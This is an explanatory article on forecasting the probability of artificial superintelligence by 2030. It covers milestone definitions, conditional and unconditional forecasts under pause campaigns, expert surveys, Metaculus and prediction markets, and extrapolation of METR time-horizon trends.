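# Forecasting the probability of artificial superintelligence by 2030 and the effect of pause campaigns on it

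## What superintelligence by 2030 means

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025), a detailed scenario of how ASI might come about, notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said the company is aiming for it. Forecasters now publish probabilities that ASI will exist by particular years, including 2030, while campaigners press companies and governments to halt or slow its development. A forecast such as "40% by 2030" means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone, the exact deadline, whether the system must only exist or also be on sale, and whether the figure allows for a deliberate slowdown.

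As of December 2026 no AI system meets the definition of superintelligence, but some already produce first-rate research. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent results a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft patches, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI also speeds up its own development. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give that estimate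 as their main reason for expecting the next milestones sooner (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026).

### The milestones

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work. The term is loose, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using it. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation of future AI progress, instead uses narrower milestones, each with a test. The table lists them in order, with AGI added.

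| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | On 5% of the company's computing power, the AI alone matches the output of the human coders working without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | On 1% of the computing power, it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers; it is also an AC |
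| AGI | Roughly as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work | None agreed |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of US remote jobs |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | It could do those jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

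AGI's place on this line is partly a guess. AGI is weaker than TED-AI by definition, but an AI could in principle become able to do most office work either before or after it could replace a company's AI researchers.

The AI Futures Project defines ASI by its distance from human ability, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the best human at some job is 4 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches. A superintelligence must then be twice that distance above the best human, at 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. Practically no human would ever score that high, so no sample of human performance could show where that level is, and somebody would have to judge whether an AI had reached it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to check whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively that the event had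 happened, a test it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. ASI does badly on this check because a clairvoyant could watch every task an AI performed in 2030 and still be unsure whether it was at 9 standard deviations or 12. That uncertainty matters much more if AI takes years to pass through the range than if it takes a few months.

Leaving AGI aside and ignoring the tests' limits on computing power, no milestone in the table is more likely to be reached by a given date than those above it, because a superintelligence would also qualify as a TED-AI and a SAR is by definition an AC. How much the probability falls depends on the time between milestones. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance within three. On those numbers, the probability of ASI by the end of 2030 would be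 only 60% even if the automated coder were certain to arrive on the last day of 2027.

The length of the gap is poorly known. In the project's simulations, the step from SAR to ASI sometimes takes months, and sometimes self-improvement stalls until developers add more computing power. The length depends heavily on how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Lifland set that parameter at 2.1 until August 2026, when he raised it to 2.3 in an update from the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, sets it at 3.0. According to the AI Futures Project, changing only this value in Kokotajlo's version of the model, from 3.0 to the older 2.1, lengthened the gap between automated coder and ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

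Writers also define superintelligence differently. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw a "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he used the word for systems that automate AI research or do all digital tasks, which are SAR and TED-AI in the table. Genewein and colleagues describe ASI as more capable than large organisations of humans, which may well be a higher bar than beating the best individual. Such differences in wording can affect a forecast more than everything else combined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

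### The deadline and the event

"By 2030" can mean before 1 January 2030 or on or before 31 December 2030, a difference of a year. Metaculus tells question writers to prefer "before" to "by" because of this ambiguity, and its *FAQ* defines "before 2010" as before midnight, Coordinated Universal Time, at the start of 1 January 2010. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of AI experts, reports one of its results as "2030 or earlier", which includes the whole year. The AI Futures Project has given probabilities "by Jan 2030", which excludes nearly all of the year, but when it charts its authors' old predictions it treats a bare "2030" as the middle of that year. From here on, "by 2030" means on or before 31 December 2030 unless a forecaster sets another deadline.

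"Superintelligence by 2030" could also refer to any of several events. A company first builds a system, then may use it internally and may later sell it, and the effects on the economy come later still. Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and released it on 7 April, six weeks later. The delay could be far longer for a system that its makers thought dangerous or too useful to share.

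Some definitions concern the later stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to be commercially available and to cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. AGI must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The paper forecasts the year when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast "transformative AI", a still later stage defined by an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution.

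Superintelligence by 2030, as defined above, means that the first such system exists by that date, even if a company keeps it private. A ban on releasing new models would delay AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, but it might not delay the first superintelligence if companies continued training in private.

### Probabilities over dates

Superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, if at all, so forecasters cannot work out its probability by counting how often it happens in repeated trials. A forecaster who gives it a 40% probability is stating a degree of confidence, one that would make a bet at odds of 3 to 2 against fair. One outcome cannot show whether 40% was the right number, but other people can check the forecaster's record over many questions. About 40% of the events given a 40% probability should have happened. Metaculus scores its users this way.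 It also notes that forecasters can predict some events, such as eclipses, with near certainty, but can predict only the odds for others, such as a close horse race.

For an event with an unknown date T, the most useful object is the cumulative probability F(t), the probability that T falls on or before the date t. It never goes down as t moves later. The probability of arrival between two dates is the difference between the two values of F. Here is an invented forecast of the arrival of superintelligence, made at the end of 2026:

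| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | F at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 8% | 48% |
| 2031 | 7% | 55% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 75% |
| 2037–2056 | 20% | 95% |
| 2057–2076 | 5% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. There is more total probability in the later blocks, but it is spread over many years. The median, the date at which F reaches 50%, falls around April 2031, and the mean, the probability-weighted average date, falls in 2035. So this forecaster gives superintelligence a less than even chance of existing by the end of 2030, even though the mode is 2028. The two readings of "by 2030" differ here by 8 percentage points (40% and 48%).

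Statisticians call such a distribution right-skewed, because its long tail points towards later dates. Forecasts of AI milestones usually have this shape because a milestone cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive indefinitely late. The AI Futures Project also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which spreads the remaining probability over more years. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast for the automation of coding had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085, more than fifty years after the median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that the year in the title had been their mode, or most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

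The mean is a poor summary of a distribution like this. Moving the last 5% in the table a hundred years later raises the mean by five years but doesn't change the median or the 2030 figure. If that 5% moves to "never", the mean no longer exists. The median can also mislead when F stays below 100%, because it may be conditional on the event happening. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. The probability by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, though medians taken across a panel do not multiply exactly. The probability reaches 50% some years after 2050.

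### Forecasts with and without a slowdown

A pause is a deliberate halt to some or all development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Pacing means deliberately slowing that development without halting it. A pause campaign is organised pressure on companies or governments to do either. Lifland and colleagues joined the call for a pause in the same post as their forecast. Their ideal is an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A campaign can affect the forecast by making a slowdown more likely or longer. In the invented table, a slowdown that delayed every arrival date by exactly one year would cut the 2030 figure from 48% to 40%. A campaign that raised the chance of such a slowdown by ten percentage points would cut the 2030 figure by less than one point.

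A no-slowdown forecast assumes that no substantial deliberate slowdown takes place. An unconditional forecast allows for one, weighted by how likely it is. Writing S for a slowdown, the two connect as follows:

P(ASI by 2030) = P(S) × P(ASI by 2030 | S) + P(no S) × P(ASI by 2030 | no S)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the table's 48% is the probability of ASI by 2030 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would lower that probability to 30%, the unconditional probability is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 48%, or about 43%. Two people who agree on every technical question could therefore publish different numbers if one reports the conditional probability and the other the unconditional one.

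Even specialists have confused forecasts that account for slowdowns with forecasts that assume none. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project disclosed that its forecasters had not all been making the same assumption. The supplementary materials to their model had implied that they were adjusting for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They settled on forecasting what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing at the likelihood of various slowdowns. By November their wording was "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The two phrases arguably differ slightly, since a recession could cut AI companies' funding and slow them down without anyone intending it.

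The correction makes the project's older forecasts harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, posted in January 2026, describes "all-things-considered" forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world. The label means that the forecaster has adjusted a model's output for what the model leaves out, such as shortages of training data or mistakes nobody has found yet. Although the description sounds unconditional, these forecasts may or may not account for a deliberate slowdown.

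Governments and companies are probably more willing to slow AI down when it is advancing alarmingly fast. If so, progress is more likely to have been disappointing anyway in the futures where nobody slows down. The formula uses the probability of ASI within those futures. But "as fast as is technically feasible" reads more like a question about how likely ASI by 2030 would be if everyone kept going at full speed whatever happened. That probability should be somewhat higher, so using it unadjusted in the formula would overstate the unconditional probability, though by how much is hard to say.

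A no-slowdown forecast may also never be tested. When Metaculus runs a pair of conditional questions, it annuls the one whose condition isn't met and scores only the other. Similarly, a long pause beginning in 2027 would make it impossible to score any no-slowdown forecast for 2030.

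## Reading expert surveys, forecasting panels and prediction markets

The questions in the large surveys, panels and markets are mostly about AGI, and many require a date as the answer. Converting the answers into a probability of superintelligence by 2030 requires some arithmetic, as well as assumptions the respondents didn't make. The resulting probabilities range from about 3% to more than 70% for events called AGI, and from below 1% to nearly 20% for superintelligence.

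### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. Its experts answer alongside members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Fewer than half of them were technical, even counting everyone from industry.

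The AGI forecast mentioned earlier comes from Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median forecasts for the date were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July and produced no new date.

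The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate can delay the date. The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be on the scale of agriculture's or greater. Their AGI answers imply only a 0.8 × 25% = 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of that gap comes from comparing a mean with medians, but some experts probably also expect enormous effects from systems that wouldn't meet the definition of AGI.

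The published wording of LEAP's AGI question includes no instruction to assume uninterrupted development. Weeks later, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). LEAP's AGI dates are therefore best read as unconditional forecasts that already include some allowance for slowdowns.

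### From quartiles to 2030

The conversion multiplies two probabilities:

P(AGI by 2030) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2030 | AGI before 2100)

The first figure is 80%, but nobody asked respondents for the second. The earliest point the institute reported is 25% by 2039, so the forecaster has to guess how that 25% is spread over the years up to 2039.

One common guess is a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Count time from 1 May 2026 and treat each year as its midpoint. The lower quartile is then 13.2 years away, the median 24.2 years and the end of 2030 4.7 years. On a bell curve the lower quartile is 0.674 standard deviations below the median, which gives the width σ and then the position z of the deadline:

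σ = (ln 24.2 − ln 13.2) / 0.674 = 0.90

z = (ln 4.7 − ln 24.2) / 0.90 = −1.82

About 3.4% of a bell curve lies below −1.82. Multiplying by 80% gives 2.7%, or roughly 3%.

The alternative is to spread the first 25% evenly over the years to 2039. The period to the end of 2030 then gets 4.7/13.2 of that 25%, or 8.9%. Multiplying by 80% gives about 7%. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts, gives about 5% when fitted to the same two points.

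We can't tell from the survey which curve is right. The lognormal puts the upper quartile at 2070, about five years later than the experts' 2065. That error is tolerable, but it doesn't show how well the curve fits the early years. The lognormal also gives only about a 1 in 5,000 chance for the first twelve months, a number that comes from the curve's behavior near zero and not from any expert. The institute's summary gives only a median year for superforecasters, and a lognormal with that median and the experts' σ gives a probability of about 4%.

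Another difficulty is that the quartiles are medians taken across the panel, one question at a time, so the resulting curve may not match any panelist's beliefs. Medians also hide minority views. If 80 panelists out of 100 gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and the other 20 gave it 40%, the median would be 1% and the mean nearly 9%. Such splits could well exist, since *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. The 3–7% range therefore describes the middle of the panel, and the panel's average could be a good deal higher.

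*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the institute misreported the panel's answers about scenarios for 2030.

### The AI Impacts surveys and the effect of wording

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who publish at the leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on 738 respondents from the summer of 2022 and 2,778 from October 2023. The second survey produced the dates 2047 and 2116 mentioned earlier for two versions of almost the same event.

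In one version, "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 1,714 people who answered it in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Another 774 answers concerned the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and there the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date 2116. Both versions ask what is feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it. Since the deadline falls near or between the published points, interpolation is safer here than with LEAP:

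| Wording | 10% by | 50% by | Implied probability by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 16–19% |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 4–5% |

In each row, one end of the range comes from a straight line and the other from a lognormal curve.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the tasks and occupations forecasts. Respondents asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. This may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", which brings it closer to a no-slowdown forecast.

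The form of the question matters about as much. Half of the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would arrive within 10, 20 or 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For the all-tasks milestone, the 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. If both groups' curves had the same relative width as the combined one, the probability by 2030 would be about 13% in the first format and 27% in the second. LEAP's panel also gave years for set probabilities, the format that produced earlier dates in this survey, so asking the panel directly about 2030 might produce an even lower number than the conversion does.

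The 2023 survey gives a higher figure for 2030 than the 2026 one, which is odd, especially as "every task" includes physical work. Part of the difference probably comes from how the answers were combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves, so a minority who gave early dates still raised the 2030 figure. A system would also become feasible before it was on sale and most of a panel accepted it as AGI.

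A forecast this old also needs a correction for the time that has passed. The lognormal curve fitted to the all-tasks answers gave a probability of about 7% to dates before December 2026, and no such machine has arrived. Removing that 7% and rescaling the rest lowers the 19% to (19 − 7) / (100 − 7), or about 13%. This corrects only for the non-arrival. Respondents who had watched three years of fast progress would presumably have changed their other answers too.

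AI researchers know the technology, but as Grace and colleagues point out, they are not trained forecasters, and politics and money also affect when the technology arrives. Survey results also depend on who responds. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass humans at all tasks significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America. But most groups responded at similar rates, so selection bias within the invited population looks modest.

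Paying people for accuracy should make them more careful, and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2022 tournament. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* analyses the results. For questions that would resolve too late to score, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The AI specialists gave 9%, but there were only five of them.

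An unpaid follow-up survey shows how inconsistent such estimates can be. Twenty-three AI specialists gave a median 5% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. They also gave a 15% chance to "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as that same growth. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because growth by 2070 would also count as growth before 2100. When a group's answers are inconsistent by a factor of three, a difference between 3% and 7% is well within the noise.

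### Metaculus and the markets

Metaculus publishes a prediction that combines its users' forecasts. Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set out its main AGI question, which requires a single system to pass several tests. In one, the system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. In another, it must control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. Manifold has a copy of the question on its play-money market, with the same title and rules. The event in both questions is harder than LEAP's because it requires physical skill, but easier because the system doesn't have to master every office job.

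The Metaculus median moved later during 2025 and has since moved partway back. In February 2025 it was April 2030, with quartiles at October 2026 and April 2038. By mid-October 2025 it was October 2033, and by the end of that month it was June 2033, with quartiles at October 2028 and June 2045. By 20 March 2026 it was August 2032. Drawing straight lines between the quartiles gives a probability by the end of 2030 of 52% for the February 2025 forecast and 37% for the late October one. If the whole late October curve moved ten months earlier along with its median, the March 2026 probability is about 41%.

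A lognormal curve gives 39% instead of 37% for October. The choice of curve matters little because the deadline lies between two points that people forecast. The Manifold copy is less useful here. In April 2026 it showed an "expected" year of 2036, which is a mean, and a mean alone isn't enough to calculate a probability for 2030 or earlier.

On real-money markets, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 73 cents corresponds roughly to a 73% probability. The best-known AGI contracts are on Kalshi, a US exchange. Solflare, a cryptocurrency service, shows the prices and rules in its listings *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* is another play-money market, which resolves based on what an AI can do.

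| What has to happen | Deadline | Date of figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system passes the Metaculus tests | End of 2030 | March 2026 | about 41% (interpolated) |
| OpenAI announces AGI (Kalshi) | End of 2029 | April 2026 | 44% |
| Someone publicly demonstrates an AI with expert-level skill in at least five fields and other abilities (Manifold) | End of 2029 | May 2026 | 50% |
| Any company announces AGI (Kalshi) | End of 2030 | June 2026 | 73% |

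The Kalshi contracts concern announcements of AGI. Under the June rules, any company, however small, can settle the contract by officially stating that it has achieved AGI, but claims of "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems do not count. A company could make the claim for publicity or avoid it for legal reasons. The June prices imply that 7% of the probability falls in 2029 and only 2% in 2030. A forecast of technical progress would be unlikely to fall so sharply, although a few careless trades might produce the same pattern. The 73% therefore has little bearing on superintelligence and should not be averaged with the other figures.

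Traders lose money when they are wrong, while survey respondents generally face no penalty. But this incentive to be accurate is weak for distant events. Suppose a trader in June 2026 was sure that the contract, priced at 73 cents, should be priced at 68. The opposite side would cost 27 cents and be worth 32, an expected gain of about 19% by January 2031. That is less than 4% a year before fees, with the whole stake at risk. A trader who expects AGI to overturn the economy may also care little about a payout that arrives afterwards.

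Thin trading makes this worse. Manifold's 50% came from about ten traders using play money and may just be the market's opening price. The Information reported bets of nearly $10 million on the latest OpenAI model, which suggests that money goes to questions that settle soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a few questions of general interest and that people game the rules for settling them.

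### From AGI to superintelligence

Using an AGI forecast to predict when superintelligence will arrive also requires an estimate of the time between the two. The Metaculus question *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covers the number of months from "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In October 2025, its 332 forecasters had a median of about 33 months. A related question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020), concerns a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Its median was 22 months, with quartiles of 9 and 135 months, so the middle half of the distribution runs from less than a year to more than eleven years.

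AI researchers expected a much longer gap. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of surpassing them at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The median respondent also gave about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, which is hard to reconcile with such a long gap.

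To combine the two steps, take each month m in which AGI might arrive and ask whether the gap would fit into the time left:

P(ASI by 2030) = sum over m of P(AGI arrives in m) × P(gap ≤ time from m to the end of 2030)

In March 2026, Metaculus put the chance of AGI by the deadline at 41%. If that probability is spread evenly over the 57 months to the deadline, an average of about 28 months would remain after AGI arrived. With a lognormal curve fitted to the Metaculus gap between AGI and superintelligence, superintelligence would follow in time in about 43% of those cases, so the chance of superintelligence by the deadline would be 0.41 × 0.43, or 18%. With a curve fitted to the AI researchers' answers, it would follow in time in about 11% of cases, and the chance would be 5%.

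| Source of the AGI forecast | AGI by 2030 | ASI by 2030, Metaculus gap | ASI by 2030, AI researchers' gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Wave 8 | 3–7% | 1–3% | below 1% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | 41% | 18% | 5% |

These results are probably too low, for two reasons. The Metaculus gap starts from weak AGI, an easier milestone than the one used for the 41% estimate, so less of the gap should remain once the harder milestone is reached. The calculation also treats the length of the gap as independent of the AGI date. If AI turns out to be good at improving AI, AGI will probably arrive early and the gap will probably be short, so superintelligence by 2030 is most likely in the scenarios where AGI arrives by 2028.

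The probability that superintelligence exists could also exceed the top of LEAP's 3–7% range. Multiplying by the chance of a short gap assumes that AGI comes first, but a superintelligence that a company kept to itself would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition.

The Metaculus gap between weak AGI and superintelligence is close to what one specialist, Lifland, expected at about the same time. The fitted curve gives a 31% chance of superintelligence within one year of weak AGI and 52% within three. Lifland's figures in December 2025 were 30% and 60%, counting from the automated coder instead of weak AGI. The AI researchers' answers are far from both sets of figures, and they date from 2023, when the idea of AI doing AI research was much more speculative.

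### Answers older than the evidence

All these figures predate November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. The LEAP panelists had answered six months before that report.

Large groups sometimes change their forecasts quickly. In the AI Impacts surveys, the date for machines surpassing humans at all tasks came forward by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, after changing by only one year in the previous six. LEAP's experts have been steadier. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, those who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. If they brought their median AGI date forward by a decade, to 2040, and kept the same relative spread, the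 lognormal conversion would still give only about a 9% chance of AGI by 2030.

Whether forecasters should revise their estimates further depends partly on their record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of progress most and experts somewhat less.

AI systems can provide fresher answers. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Anyone could ask one of them the exact question today, with the deadline and definition spelled out, and ask it again every week. But Alexander notes that researchers still have to learn how far this success carries over to unusual questions, and the arrival of superintelligence is a very unusual one.

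## Extrapolating measured AI progress

Forecasters can also work from measurements instead of opinions. They pick something that has grown steadily, such as the length of the tasks AI can do, and calculate when it will reach a level that they think marks a milestone. If the quantity doubles every D months, stands at x today and must reach L, the wait in months is

t = D × log₂(L / x)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 1 to 8 takes three doublings, or 15 months if each takes 5 months. The forecaster then changes D, x and L one at a time to see how much each affects the date. L is usually the most uncertain because nobody has yet seen an AI reach the milestone. Most of the good measurements are of coding, so this method usually produces a date for the automated coder, and forecasting superintelligence requires a further step. The method also produces a no-slowdown forecast, since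 it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue.

### Time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

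The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, and AI agents usually finish much faster than the humans did. It also averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

In early 2026 the horizon grew faster than even well-informed people expected. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Five weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but noted that the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The models could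 by then do nearly all of METR's test tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Suppose the target is a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that takes 3.8 doublings:

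| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 |

Extending the 89-day trend from the two ends of Opus 4.6's confidence interval gives June 2026 and April 2027. The recent rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast period to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Once that training uses a large share of a company's computing budget, spending on it can't keep growing much faster than the budget.

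The slope of the trend is more reliable than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, equivalent to about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If its estimates for long tasks are systematically off, the recent acceleration could be partly an artefact.

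The tasks are also cleaner than real work because they are self-contained and a computer can check whether they were done successfully. A January note on the method's limitations by one of its main authors (METR, 2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would be a lag of five doublings, or about 22 months at 131 days each. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. But Naam's METR figures are converted from another index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion.

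Forecasters then have to decide what horizon an automated coder would have. For *AI 2027*, Lifland required ten years of human work at 80% success for a similar milestone, while a co-author required six weeks. Their requirements differ 80-fold, or by more than six doublings. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his own requirement from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time he had just adopted. Together with new data, these changes moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

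### Exponential and faster growth

In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. In faster-than-exponential, or superexponential, growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. There are endless ways to draw such a curve. The one in the *AI 2027* model made each doubling 10% quicker than the last, so that n doublings took

t = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where T is the length of the first doubling. The model started in 2025 with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research, the two curves give these waits:

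| 80% horizon to reach | Doublings | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| Ten working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The higher bar for the required horizon adds 31 months to the forecast on the exponential curve but only 9 on the other curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that second curve the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, so no number of doublings can take longer than that. The forecast there is more sensitive to the 10% figure. Reaching a ten-year horizon takes 51 months if the reduction is 5%, and 28 months if it is 15%.

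Lifland's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI much better than humans at everything would succeed at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth can never reach. He also argues that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills that an AI can reuse, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require less new ability than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks.

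The first argument is sound, but it shows only that growth must eventually speed up, which could happen at a horizon of a month or of a century. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. The shorter doubling times since 2024 could be the beginning of superexponential growth or a one-off switch to a faster exponential. According to METR's January note, changing only the setting that controls this in the AI Futures Model can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

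### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The forecasters had fixed the 10% without justifying it or allowing for uncertainty, and the curve reached infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a most likely date in mid-2026 and a median of 2035. titotal also found places where the code did not match the written description, and showed that many other curves fit the historical data but give very different dates.

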